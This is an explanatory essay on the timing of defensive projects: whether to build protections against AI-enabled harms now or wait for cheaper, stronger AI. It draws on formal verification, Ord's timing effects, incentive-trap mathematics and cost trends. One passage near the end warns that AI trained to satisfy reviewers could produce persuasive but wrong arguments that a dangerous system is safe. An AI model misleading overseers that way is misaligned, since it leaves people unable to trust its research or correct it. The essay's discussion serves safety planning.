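# Building AI defenses now or waiting for stronger AI to build them

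## What is the choice between building now and waiting?

AI makes some kinds of harm easier, such as breaking into computer systems or designing dangerous viruses, but it also helps people defend against them. The models used for defense are improving fast and getting cheaper. A defense that would take a skilled team a year to build with today's models may take next year's models a few weeks. People planning a defense therefore have to decide when to build it as well as how. Starting early can waste money and the time of scarce experts on something that later AI would have produced for very little, but waiting too long can leave people without the defense when the attack comes.

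Suppose a small team of engineers maintains a software library, a package of ready-made code that many other programs rely on. In December 2025, they want to rid it of security flaws for good. One way is formal verification, which means writing a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do, and then proving that the code always does it. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs have historically taken years of expert effort, which put them out of reach for most real software. But the team has a reason to wait. That same month, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, because language models could write the proofs and a small, trusted checking program would reject any wrong ones.

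Ten months later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). If the team had started its own proofs by hand in December, it would probably still have been working on them when the announcement came.

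But waiting also had risks. Axios, in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), reported in February that another Claude model had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Attackers can use such a model too. OpenNET reports that while writing the October proofs, Claude also repaired hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow the memory set aside for them. Some had gone unnoticed for years, so maintainers who only waited for the proof in 2026 left such bugs unfixed until October. The proof models a single-threaded program on one type of chip, RISC-V, and errors can still arise when several threads run at once or when hardware malfunctions.

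### Terms

The team was comparing two supplies of *AI labor*, the useful work that AI systems do, which people buy as computing time or access to a model. "Weak" AI means the models available when a team is planning, and "strong" AI means the models people expect later. The Claude that wrote the October proofs was therefore strong AI to a team planning in 2025 but will be weak AI to a team planning in 2028.

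A *defensive project* is work whose main purpose is to prevent, withstand or recover from a harmful use or failure of AI. Examples include verifying a software library to guard against hacking with AI, and stockpiling masks in case someone uses AI to help design a virus.

The *lead time* of a project runs from its start until the defense is in use where people need it. It has two parts, building and deployment, and better AI may shorten one much more than the other. Claude cut the building time for the library proofs from years to weeks. A faster prover does little to speed up deployment, because the maintainers have to accept the repaired code and publish a new release, and then everyone whose product contains an old copy has to replace it.

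The *deadline* is the date when the threat becomes serious enough that the defense must be working. The last safe day to start is the deadline minus the lead time. Suppose attackers will have a dangerous new tool in nine months, and a repaired library needs six months to reach its users. The repair must then be finished within three months, so a future model that can do the proofs in three weeks is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about ten weeks.

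The *critical period* is the possibly short time when AI is strong enough to speed up research greatly but is still under human control. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls it "crunch time" in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. She thinks it could by default last about a year. AI labor would be better during that year than ever before, but a project that takes three years to build would not finish in time if it started then. The timing of the period is uncertain. Cotra expected AI that outdoes the best human experts at any computer-based task in the early 2030s. By March 2026 she had published an article saying that she had underestimated AI's capabilities, and Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) notes that predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true.

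### Build, prepare or wait

The team has three options. It can *build* the defense now with the people and models it has, *prepare* by making only what later AI will need to build it, or *wait* and do nothing yet.

Preparation is the least obvious of these, and the October proofs are a good example. Before Claude could prove that a library was safe, someone had to define "safe" for that library. Anthropic and Theorem based the definitions on fuzz tests, which run a program on large amounts of generated input to see whether it crashes. Developers had already written these tests for all 123 libraries to catch bugs, and the two companies turned them into specifications. The developers had therefore prepared their libraries for a much stronger model without planning to.

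This sort of groundwork may become a larger share of the total effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the October work is consistent with it, since each guarantee extends only as far as the test it came from.

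Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a proposal from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends waiting in some cases because people can spend the time on other things if later AI will do a job with little effort. This differs from neglect because someone has judged that the job can be postponed and will look at it again.

A single project can also contain all three. The library team might repair the worst known flaws today, write a specification over the next few months and leave the full proof to a later model. So it is usually more useful to ask the question about each part of a defense than about the whole.

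### Four facts that decide the matter

There would be little reason to wait if AI labor were not getting cheaper. The *rate of cost decline* is how fast the price of a fixed amount and quality of AI labor falls. A high rate leads to *obsolescence*, where earlier work loses its value because later AI can redo it cheaply or no longer needs it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) cites automated translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools useless. Years spent perfecting one of those tools would have been mostly wasted, unless its translations had done some good in the meantime.

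Cheap AI labor helps less when a defense takes a long time to deploy. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which is slow even with a clever plan. She also expects AI to be better at tasks with quick feedback, such as writing code that either runs or fails, than at managing thousands of people through a year of manufacturing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, imagined an AI that designs the right device and tells its users to make ten billion of them, but cannot help make them.

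The choice also depends on when the threat will arrive, which varies greatly by threat. Some threats to software are already here. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting computer systems, mentions a spying campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably ran with the help of Anthropic's coding tool, and coding agents that can help find ways to rob financial programs holding millions of dollars. The arrival of AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong is much less certain. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. That range is too wide for a planner to just pick the middle and work back from it.

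The fourth fact is whether the defender will be able to obtain AI labor when the time comes. The argument for waiting assumes that the better model will be for sale at a price the defender can afford. Cotra can imagine a leading company keeping its best systems to itself, or valuing its computing capacity so highly for its own research that outsiders can't afford it.

Each of these facts can change the conclusion drawn from the others. A steep fall in price is a strong reason to wait if the defense takes a day to deploy, but a weak one if it must first be manufactured. In the library case, the price of proofs fell very fast and attackers were already active, which favored patching immediately and leaving the proofs for later.

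### Who has to choose

AI companies have the best access to AI labor because they own the models and decide who else can use a new one and when. Their releases also help set everyone else's deadline for building defenses. According to Cotra's reading of their published plans, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to give AI systems a growing role in making later systems safe. But a company that moves its AI labor from building better models to building defenses may fall behind a rival that does not. In his written introduction to the interview, Rob Wiblin pointed out that none of the three companies had committed to redirecting a specific amount of that labor.

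Software maintainers are in nearly the opposite position. They control the code but often little else, and others can set them a deadline. Anthropic (2026), on a public dashboard of its search for flaws in open-source software, explains that after a finding is confirmed, maintainers learn of it privately and have a limited time to issue a fix before the details become public. A maintainer can put off a full proof of the library, but needs to fix the reported flaw before that deadline.

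Charitable funders can wait more easily than most because money stays useful when plans change. They could spend it on researchers now or on AI labor later. Cotra said that, at the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and a proposal might pass through two to four layers of staff before approval. A funder that works this way can wait for better models, but it may be too slow to use them if the critical period lasts only a year.

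Governments can do things the others can't, such as ordering companies to hand over information or stocking protective equipment for a whole country. Much of this work is slow, and its benefits may come under a later administration. To illustrate this, Ord cites estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster often associated with early dates. They imply a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives in the next, with the rest spread over later terms. Ord strongly recommends that governments do more to insure against an early arrival.

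### How the question arose

The question predates the AI models that now make it pressing. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when people should work on preventing catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future. He generally advised gathering people, money and a sense of direction early and leaving most of the specific research for later. He briefly mentioned that early research might be wasted because better tools might later make it easier. He had in mind human researchers with a good deal of time, and cited a survey in which the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

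By 2025 the better AI tools had begun to do some of the research themselves. In March 2025 Forethought proposed deliberately speeding up certain protective uses of AI, including forecasting, treaty verification, screening for dangerous pathogens and AI safety research. It suggested that perhaps 30% of people working to reduce existential risk should focus on this. The proposal is a form of *differential technological development*, which means advancing protective technology ahead of the dangerous technology it guards against. This can be done by speeding up the protective technology or slowing down the dangerous technology. Forethought focused on speeding up protection, partly because a group can do that without first getting everyone else to agree.

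In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published the following February, Cotra moved the discussion from particular tools to AI labor in general, with a plan to turn much of that labor toward defense during the critical period. Others have applied the question to a single field, such as cybersecurity. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests using AI tools that exist or are just emerging to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, provided that each project has a concrete plan for getting the verified code adopted. It also calls for more benchmarks for writing specifications and proofs. Developers could use these standard tests to measure and improve their models, preparing later ones for larger projects.

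## What are the arguments for starting early and for waiting?

In his 2014 essay, Ord described five effects that make the value of an hour of protective work depend on when it is done. Nearsightedness favors working later, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favor working sooner. These effects also matter for a defender who expects to buy AI labor.

### Ord's five effects

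*Nearsightedness* means people see a distant threat less clearly than a close one, so early work is more likely to be misdirected. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that other researchers would have done her work anyway. Similarly, a bank preparing for AI-assisted fraud might spend years on a filter for badly written emails, only for criminals to start phoning its customers with cloned voices. A bank that waited for the first such calls would know what to build, but some customers would already have lost money.

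The prospect of better tools is a separate reason to wait. Even engineers who know exactly which proof they need save effort if a later model can write it.

*Course setting* is work that corrects the direction of other work. For example, a health agency might plan to spend the same sum every year for ten years on drugs against one strain of flu, when masks and air filters would protect people from many viruses. An analyst who points this out after one year can redirect nine years of spending, but after nine years there is only one year of spending left to redirect.

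*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A software team that learns to write specifications in its first year can use that skill on every library it verifies afterwards. Organizations can improve themselves too, and Ord thinks lowering their risk of collapse is especially valuable.

*Growth* means using labor now to get more labor later. Ord estimates that money in a bank or the stock market would buy twice as much labor after two or three decades, and that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could bring in a hundred hours of labor. An expert in software verification could get this kind of return by teaching a course, if some of the students went on to teach their own. Ord warns that a movement can grow too fast, which may change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

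*Serial depth* is the number of stages that must happen one after another. Researchers must design a vaccine before they can test it, and test it before factories make millions of doses. More staff can shorten a stage but can't change the order. Ord was least certain of this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues against leaving safety research until powerful AI is almost here. He says that new concepts may take years to work out and further years before most experts accept them, and that hiring a hundred times as many people does not make this happen a hundred times faster. Strong AI may weaken part of his argument, since a model can write and debug software much faster than a team of people. It will probably help less with persuading skeptical experts, or with a vaccine trial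 that has to follow volunteers for months.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. He thought it equally plausible that early work on growth or direction produces ten times as much value. Both figures are guesses. He allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a threat is real or makes a subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

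### If there is less time, or nobody knows how much

Ord based his guesses on the assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A shorter wait leaves less time for growth. Savings that earn 3% a year roughly double in 25 years but gain only 16% in five. Nearsightedness also matters less, because a threat five years away is easier to see clearly. The philosopher Will MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. On that schedule, Ord's case for postponing specific research is much weaker.

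Cotton-Barratt (2015), replying to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about when the threat will arrive is a further reason to do some direct work early. Only the people working now can prepare for a threat that arrives early, while many people will have had time to work on one that arrives late.

Cotton-Barratt compared a unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with a unit aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. His model assumes that an extra unit is worth less the more work a problem will receive in total, so ten times as much work makes each extra unit worth a tenth as much. Three ratios then give the answer. Using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late problem would receive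 10 times as much work:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

So a unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. But only five people estimated the last ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 instead of 10 lowers the result to about 0.5, which makes work on the late scenario worth more. Work on the late scenario is also worth more, by a factor of about 1.5, in a second model where work done today attracts more work in the future. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, with a weak case for shifting more effort to early arrival.

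The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presents a later, more detailed model that also supports spending sooner. The model accounts for AI timelines and growth in funding, and it suggests that following earlier recommendations to spend just over 1% a year could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule.

Waiting can also mean losing some opportunities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against leaving almost every problem to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), even if it will reliably do what people intend. The paper accepts waiting on some problems, such as those that advanced nanotechnology may bring. But countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. The United States and China could also agree today to respect each other's sovereignty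 whichever of them develops superintelligence first, but once one of them has it, that country will have little reason to sign.

### The case for speeding up protective tools

Ten years after his reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt returned to the question with Lizka Vaintrob in Forethought's March 2025 proposal. They accept that general progress in AI largely determines when a protective tool becomes possible. But there is often a delay before anyone can use the tool, and people can shorten it by, for example, collecting training data in advance. This may save only weeks or months for tools that companies are already racing to build, but Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob think it could save many months or even years for tools that are harder to imagine or less profitable.

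Their main argument is that speeding up a defense slightly can make it arrive before the threat instead of after it. Suppose AI that helps people design dangerous viruses becomes widely available in month 12, and companies that make DNA to order get software to recognize such designs in month 14. If each unprotected month carries a 30% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack during the gap is 51%. Having the software ready two months sooner would close the gap. If the software were due in month 30 instead, the same two months would lower the chance of an attack during the gap only from 99.8% to 99.7%.

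The 30% monthly risk is invented and deliberately high. At 1%, two months would be worth nearly the same in both cases, and reversing the order would have no special importance. So the argument is strongest for threats that people will exploit soon after they become possible.

Getting a tool a month earlier also matters more when AI is improving quickly. In a recorded discussion of the proposal, Vaintrob imagined negotiators using a set of AI tools to work on a treaty. If the next version is much better, having it a month earlier could make a large difference to the talks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that getting AI labor in general a few months earlier could provide a huge amount of it at a crucial time, or make it available before the problem it is needed for arises.

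Forethought also suggests using AI on protective work before it seems worth the trouble, because people then learn which tasks they can hand over to it. This learning is self-improvement in Ord's sense, and the skill may last after the tool they learned on is out of date.

### Three ways the effort could be wasted

Companies may do the work anyway, so a charity that pays for a useful tool may only displace an investor who would have paid for it a little later. Forethought replies in its appendices that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose tools with few paying customers. Vaintrob's interviewer raised this objection about cybersecurity, where he expected AI companies to spend billions protecting themselves. Vaintrob answered that governments and biotechnology companies still spend too little. The October 2026 library proofs are some evidence for the interviewer's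 view, since an AI company helped produce them. Forethought's reply is more convincing for tools like disease-monitoring systems, where the people who benefit are mostly not the ones who would have to pay.

Later automation may also make work done now very easy to repeat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to speed up the search dramatically, more manual work today helps only until the AI arrives and produces far more results. Forethought suggests choosing work that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments that can't run faster than the biological processes they study.

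Vaintrob adds that a short-lived improvement can still be worth having if it comes at a dangerous time between two generations of models. She recalls a 2023 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that better prompts, extra training and supporting software could improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in its initial training. The next model may wipe out that lead, but some of the benefits can last. For instance, a better forecasting tool might gather data that later tools use. If nothing lasts and no attack comes before the next model does, the spending will have served only as insurance against an attack.

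The remaining objection is that the technical foundations may change, as they did when deep learning replaced earlier translation tools. A defense that depends on the quirks of one model may not work with the next. In response, Forethought suggests aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and investing in things that many kinds of AI can use. A good dataset is more likely to remain useful than *scaffolding*, the software that connects a particular model to tools and guides it through a task.

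These last two replies are hard to act on together, because work that AI will be slow to take over is often slow for everyone and so may not produce results soon. The projects that avoid both objections are slow ones that don't depend on any particular model, such as testing a vaccine or getting hospitals to install better ventilation.

### Could this speed up AI in general?

A project that improves one use of AI might also bring forward the dangerous systems it is meant to guard against. Forethought thinks this depends on the application. Software for negotiating agreements, for example, contributes little to core AI research. It might speed AI up by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, but it might also slow AI down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the overall effect to be very small.

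Automated research is different, because a system that can do research in one field may help automate research in another. Forethought would count any resulting speedup of AI as a drawback, and compare the benefit of having the application sooner with the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody built it. Forethought gives no general answer, since people disagree about how bad it would be for stronger AI to arrive earlier. The worry about speeding up AI therefore applies most to automating AI safety research, which is also one of the applications Forethought most wants to speed up.

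Byrnes rejects a bolder version of the plan, which is to develop powerful AI sooner so that safety researchers can start studying it. He compares this to putting all the safety researchers into hibernation for several years. He argues that the final period, when they can study powerful AI, will come anyway, and that rushing toward it only removes years of work they could have done first.

### Does early work add or multiply?

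Even if early work is useful, it may be tiny compared with what AI does later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 essay on AI safety, describes two views of this. On the additive view, a problem needs a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. On the multiplicative view, people increasingly direct and judge research done by AI, so what they learn now makes all of that later research more useful.

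Suppose people do 10 units of work before strong AI arrives, and AI then does 1,000. If the units simply add, the early work contributes about 1% of the total. But if people use those 10 units to find a better direction, which makes each later unit 20% more useful, their early work adds the equivalent of 200 units. Finding a better direction adds more than doing 10 units of the work directly if it improves the later work by more than 1%.

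Cheaper AI labor widens the difference between early work that only adds to the total and early work that improves what AI does later. With 100,000 later units, the same 10 early units add only 0.01% to the total, but a 20% improvement is worth 20,000 units. A fall in price is therefore a reason to postpone the first kind of work and start sooner on the second.

The additive sum also assumes that 1,000 units of AI labor are worth 1,000 times as much as one unit. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's time, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. A stronger model can solve harder problems, but until one arrives, people who can solve the problems that agents can't will account for a larger share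 of the progress than their share of the hours worked.

The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to tell which view fits a given field. AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. On the multiplicative view, the bottleneck is human judgment. One reader of the essay on the two views doubted that human judgment would remain the bottleneck for long. He expected the harder problem to be using more powerful models without causing a catastrophe, and recommended working on ways to monitor and control them. The essay's author replied that nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe scientifically, and that learning to do so requires the research the reader would put off.

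Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested how much human direction helps AI do research. Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A perfect method would score 1. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days. The copies did much better when each began from a different suggestion, however vague, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. A fixed workflow badly hurt their progress. A little direction made the AI labor much more valuable here, but someone could have written that direction the day the work began.

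In the other experiment, the AI received much more expert direction but did no better. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for correcting faults such as deception and flattery in AI models. They gave their AI researchers these ideas as starting points in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

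But both groups had also read a survey of earlier research, much of it by people. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on flattery, the AI achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%, though they tried each version only once. In the main experiment, 98% of the AI's methods for reducing flattery used a technique that researchers had published in 2023. People had also chosen the benchmarks that measured the AI's progress. The early work that helped was work people had already published or turned into a test, while a new idea from an expert added little.

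Both experiments used problems with a clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) points out that much research on controlling advanced AI has no such score, and that people make systematic errors when judging the results. If developers train AI systems to do research that satisfies human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. A large amount of AI labor could then produce a persuasive argument that a dangerous system is safe. For such research, the most useful early work may be learning how to recognize wrong answers.

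## When does waiting finish a job sooner?

A team may finish a job sooner by waiting, because starting later with a faster tool can make up for the lost time. Whether it does depends on how long the job is, how fast the tools improve and, most of all, whether people can change tools partway through.

### Jobs that can't change computers

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out the simplest case in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. In their model, a researcher with a fixed budget buys one computer and runs a calculation on it until it finishes. The job is *tied* to that computer, so it gains nothing from faster ones that go on sale later.

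Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today, and s the number of months the researcher waits before buying. The new computer will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job ends at month

s + N / 2^(s/18)

Waiting makes the first term larger and the second smaller. At this rate of improvement, delaying the purchase by a month shortens the run by about 1/26 of its length. That saves about two months on a 52-month run, but only half a month on a 13-month run. On a 26-month run, the delay saves as much time as it adds. A shorter job should therefore start at once, and a longer one should wait until computers are fast enough to do it in 26 months.

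Those 26 months are the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, which is about 2.718. The exact value is 18 / ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. If t stands for this time, the best wait for a job longer than t is

s = t ln(N/t)

and the job ends t months after it starts.

The paper's example is a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer. Dividing 41.2 by 26 gives 1.59, whose natural logarithm is 0.46, and multiplying that by 26 gives a wait of 12 months. The run then takes 26 months and ends at about month 38, 3.25 months sooner than if the researcher had started at once.

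The exact start date matters little. Waiting 6 or 18 months instead of 12 delays the finish by less than a month. But if the researcher waits more than about 26 months, the job ends later than if they had started immediately.

### Starships

A starship is also a tied job, since the crew can't change engines on the way. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap" in which people keep putting off the trip because they expect a faster ship to overtake them. His example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometers per second, the trip would take 12,000 years, according to a summary on the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he assumes growth of about 1.4% a year and concludes that the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years.

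These figures fit the formula above if the speed of ships doubles every 100 years, as Kennedy assumes in another passage. Then t is 144 years, and 144 × ln(12,000/144) is about 638. (The 1.4% is then presumably growth in something like available energy. Energy growing at that rate doubles every 50 years, and speed doubles every 100 because it grows with the square root of energy.) A ship that left in year 500 would need 375 years and would arrive about 95 years after one that left in year 635. A ship that left in year 690 would need only 100 years, but would still arrive about ten years after the one from year 635. Leaving around year 635 therefore avoids the trap, because no ship that leaves later can arrive sooner.

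*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) made two changes. The first was to take the growth rate from history. From a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 space probe, top speeds grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years. That makes t about 22 years, so there is no point in delaying a trip that already takes less than that. A trip that would take 100 years if it started today should instead start in 33 years, and would end 55 years from now.

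The second change was to cap ships' speed at the speed of light. As ships approach that limit, further progress shortens the trip less and less. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, Heller found that waiting stops being useful once ships can reach about 20% of the speed of light. He warned that growth rates are hard to predict and that small changes in them greatly affect the answer.

### AI labor that improves 13-fold a year

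AI labor is improving much faster than ships or computers did. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, but this estimate comes from only five benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. If a fixed monthly budget does get work done 13 times as fast each year as the year before, t is 12 / ln 13, or 4.7 months.

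Suppose a company wants to rewrite an old program that attackers keep breaking into. With today's model and the company's monthly budget, the rewrite would take 24 months. Suppose also that the program runs on an isolated network, where approving a model takes so long that the company has to finish the job with whichever one it starts with. The best wait is then

4.7 × ln(24/4.7) ≈ 7.7 months

By then the available model is 5.1 times as fast. The rewrite takes 4.7 months and ends at month 12.3, almost a year sooner than if the company had started immediately. The old program remains open to attack in the meantime, and the formula does not include that risk.

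The company could wait 23.8 months, do the whole rewrite in the last few days and still finish by month 24. This shows how much a tied job loses by starting too early when tools improve this fast. If tools improved threefold a year instead, the best wait would be about the same, 8.6 months, but the job would end at month 19.5, a gain of four and a half months instead of almost twelve.

Many defensive projects also have something like Heller's ceiling, because better AI speeds up only part of the work. If 12 of the 24 months go to trials that take equally long whichever model wrote the program, the formula applies only to the other 12. The best wait then falls to 4.4 months and the project ends at month 21.1, so waiting saves less than three months. If the trials took 20 months, the remaining four months of work would be shorter than t, and the company should start at once.

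### When the team can switch models

Most teams that use AI can change models partway through a job. *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a January 2024 essay in One Useful Thing, applied the starship argument to AI projects. Its author had spent years helping to build software for teaching games, and GPT-4, given a written prompt, could now do much of what that software did. "We could have waited," he wrote, but added that he could not have made the new versions without what he had learned from building the old ones. A reader pointed out that an AI project differs from a starship. When a better model comes out, the team can adopt it and keep its datasets, tests and understanding of the problem.

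A job like this is *upgradable*, and the calculation changes completely. At month u, the latest model works e^(u/t) times as fast as today's. If the company starts now and always uses the latest model, the work it has done by month T is the sum of all those speeds:

∫₀ᵀ e^(u/t) du = t (e^(T/t) − 1)

The unit is a month of work by today's model, so the job is done when this reaches 24. Solving for T gives

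T = t ln(1 + 24/t) ≈ 8.5 months

That is almost four months sooner than the best plan for the tied job. If the company starts d months late, the integral runs from d instead of 0, and the finishing date becomes

T = t ln(e^(d/t) + 24/t)

If the company delays the start by three months, T is 9.1 months, and it finishes only about 20 days later.

Waiting can never make an upgradable job finish sooner. The model available on any given day is the same whether or not the company has already started, so a late start only loses the early work. But the early work is a small part of the total. The first three months would produce 4.2 of the 24 units, while the last month alone produces 5.5, because by month 8.5 the model is about six times as fast as at the start.

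In 1999, Ron Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, set a real job of this kind, a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times. According to a news report, *This MIT puzzle was believed to be unsolvable for 35 years* (2019), he expected it to take 35 years of continuous computing if the solver moved to the fastest new computer each year. Rivest recalls in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* estimating that a 1999 computer could do 94.6 billion squarings in the first year. At that speed, the puzzle would have taken about 845 years, but he expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. On those assumptions, the first 13 years of computing would have done less than a tenth of the work.

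Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in April 2019, after three years and three months of computing. A second team used chips configured for this one task and needed two months, according to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). The team finished 25 days after Fabrot, although he had started about three years earlier.

Some jobs, such as training an AI model, are only partly upgradable. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer should start training to get the most computation done by a fixed deadline. If the developer can't change anything after the start, the answer is again t before the deadline. With their estimates, t was 3.6 years when only the price of hardware improved, and 1.2 years when training methods improved as well. A developer can add new chips during the run, so it doesn't need to wait for a larger budget.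 But the training method is more or less fixed at the start, which is a strong reason to wait for a better one. Epoch AI has since updated the growth rates and puts the longest sensible run at about nine months.

Defensive projects are often mixed in the same way, since tests and datasets usually carry over to a new model but scaffolding may not. The formula for upgradable jobs also assumes that switching takes no time, but in practice a team has to test each new model and may want to rewrite code the old one produced.

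If the rewriting company found at month 3 that none of its early work was usable, it could throw the work away, start again with the current model, and finish at month 9.1, the same as if it had waited. So for a job that a team can restart, the worst result of starting early is usually wasted money and staff time. A team that starts early risks finishing later than one that waited if it can't restart, or if it is unwilling to abandon work that has already cost a lot.

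### Finishing sooner and finishing cheaper

Waiting can save money even when it can't finish the job sooner. Suppose the rewriting company pays $10,000 a month for AI labor while the job is running. The table shows when the 24-month job would end and what it would cost.

| Start | Tied job ends | Cost | Upgradable job ends | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 24.0 | $240,000 | Month 8.5 | $85,000 |
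| Month 3 | Month 15.6 | $126,000 | Month 9.1 | $61,000 |
| Month 6 | Month 12.7 | $67,000 | Month 10.1 | $41,000 |
| Month 7.7 | Month 12.3 | $47,000 | Month 10.9 | $32,000 |
| Month 12 | Month 13.8 | $18,000 | Month 13.6 | $16,000 |

Up to month 7.7, waiting makes the tied job both faster and cheaper, so a company that cares only about time and money faces no tradeoff. With the upgradable job, waiting saves money but delays the finish. Waiting three months saves $24,000 and delays the finish by 20 days, while waiting a year saves $69,000 and delays it by five months. A company that loses $100,000 to break-ins every month should start now, and one whose old program is barely in use might reasonably wait the year.

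A fall in price does not always make a job faster, though all these figures count it as a gain in speed. When the price falls 13-fold, the same monthly budget buys 13 times as much AI labor, but that may mean 13 copies of a model working at the old speed. The job then goes faster only if the company can divide it among the copies. Much research is somewhere between proofs for separate libraries, which are easy to divide, and Rivest's puzzle, which he designed to be impossible to divide. Each squaring in the puzzle needs the result of the one before, so a thousand cheap computers would have been no faster than one.

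The other assumption is that the monthly budget is fixed. If the rewrite divides perfectly and the company has $240,000 in the bank, it could run 24 copies of today's model and finish in one month, or about 730 copies and finish in a day. How long the job takes then depends on how much the company is willing to spend at once, and the only reason left to wait is that the same work will cost less later.

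Sevilla and colleagues noticed this when they considered developers who rent their chips. Their model no longer applied, because a renter has a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more chips just before the deadline. A defender following the same plan would buy nearly all the AI labor in the last few weeks. This would be the cheapest plan by the table's measure, but it would leave almost no time to fix anything that went wrong.

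## How fast is AI labor for defensive work getting cheaper?

The company with the old program could finish almost a year sooner by waiting because each year its monthly budget bought 13 times as much AI work as the year before. That rate comes from test questions in mathematics, science and games. The price of a finished defense may fall much more slowly because it also includes work that AI does badly or can't do at all.

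### What Epoch AI measured

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch AI picked a score on each of five benchmarks, covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over three years. The cheapest price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate going back to November 2021.

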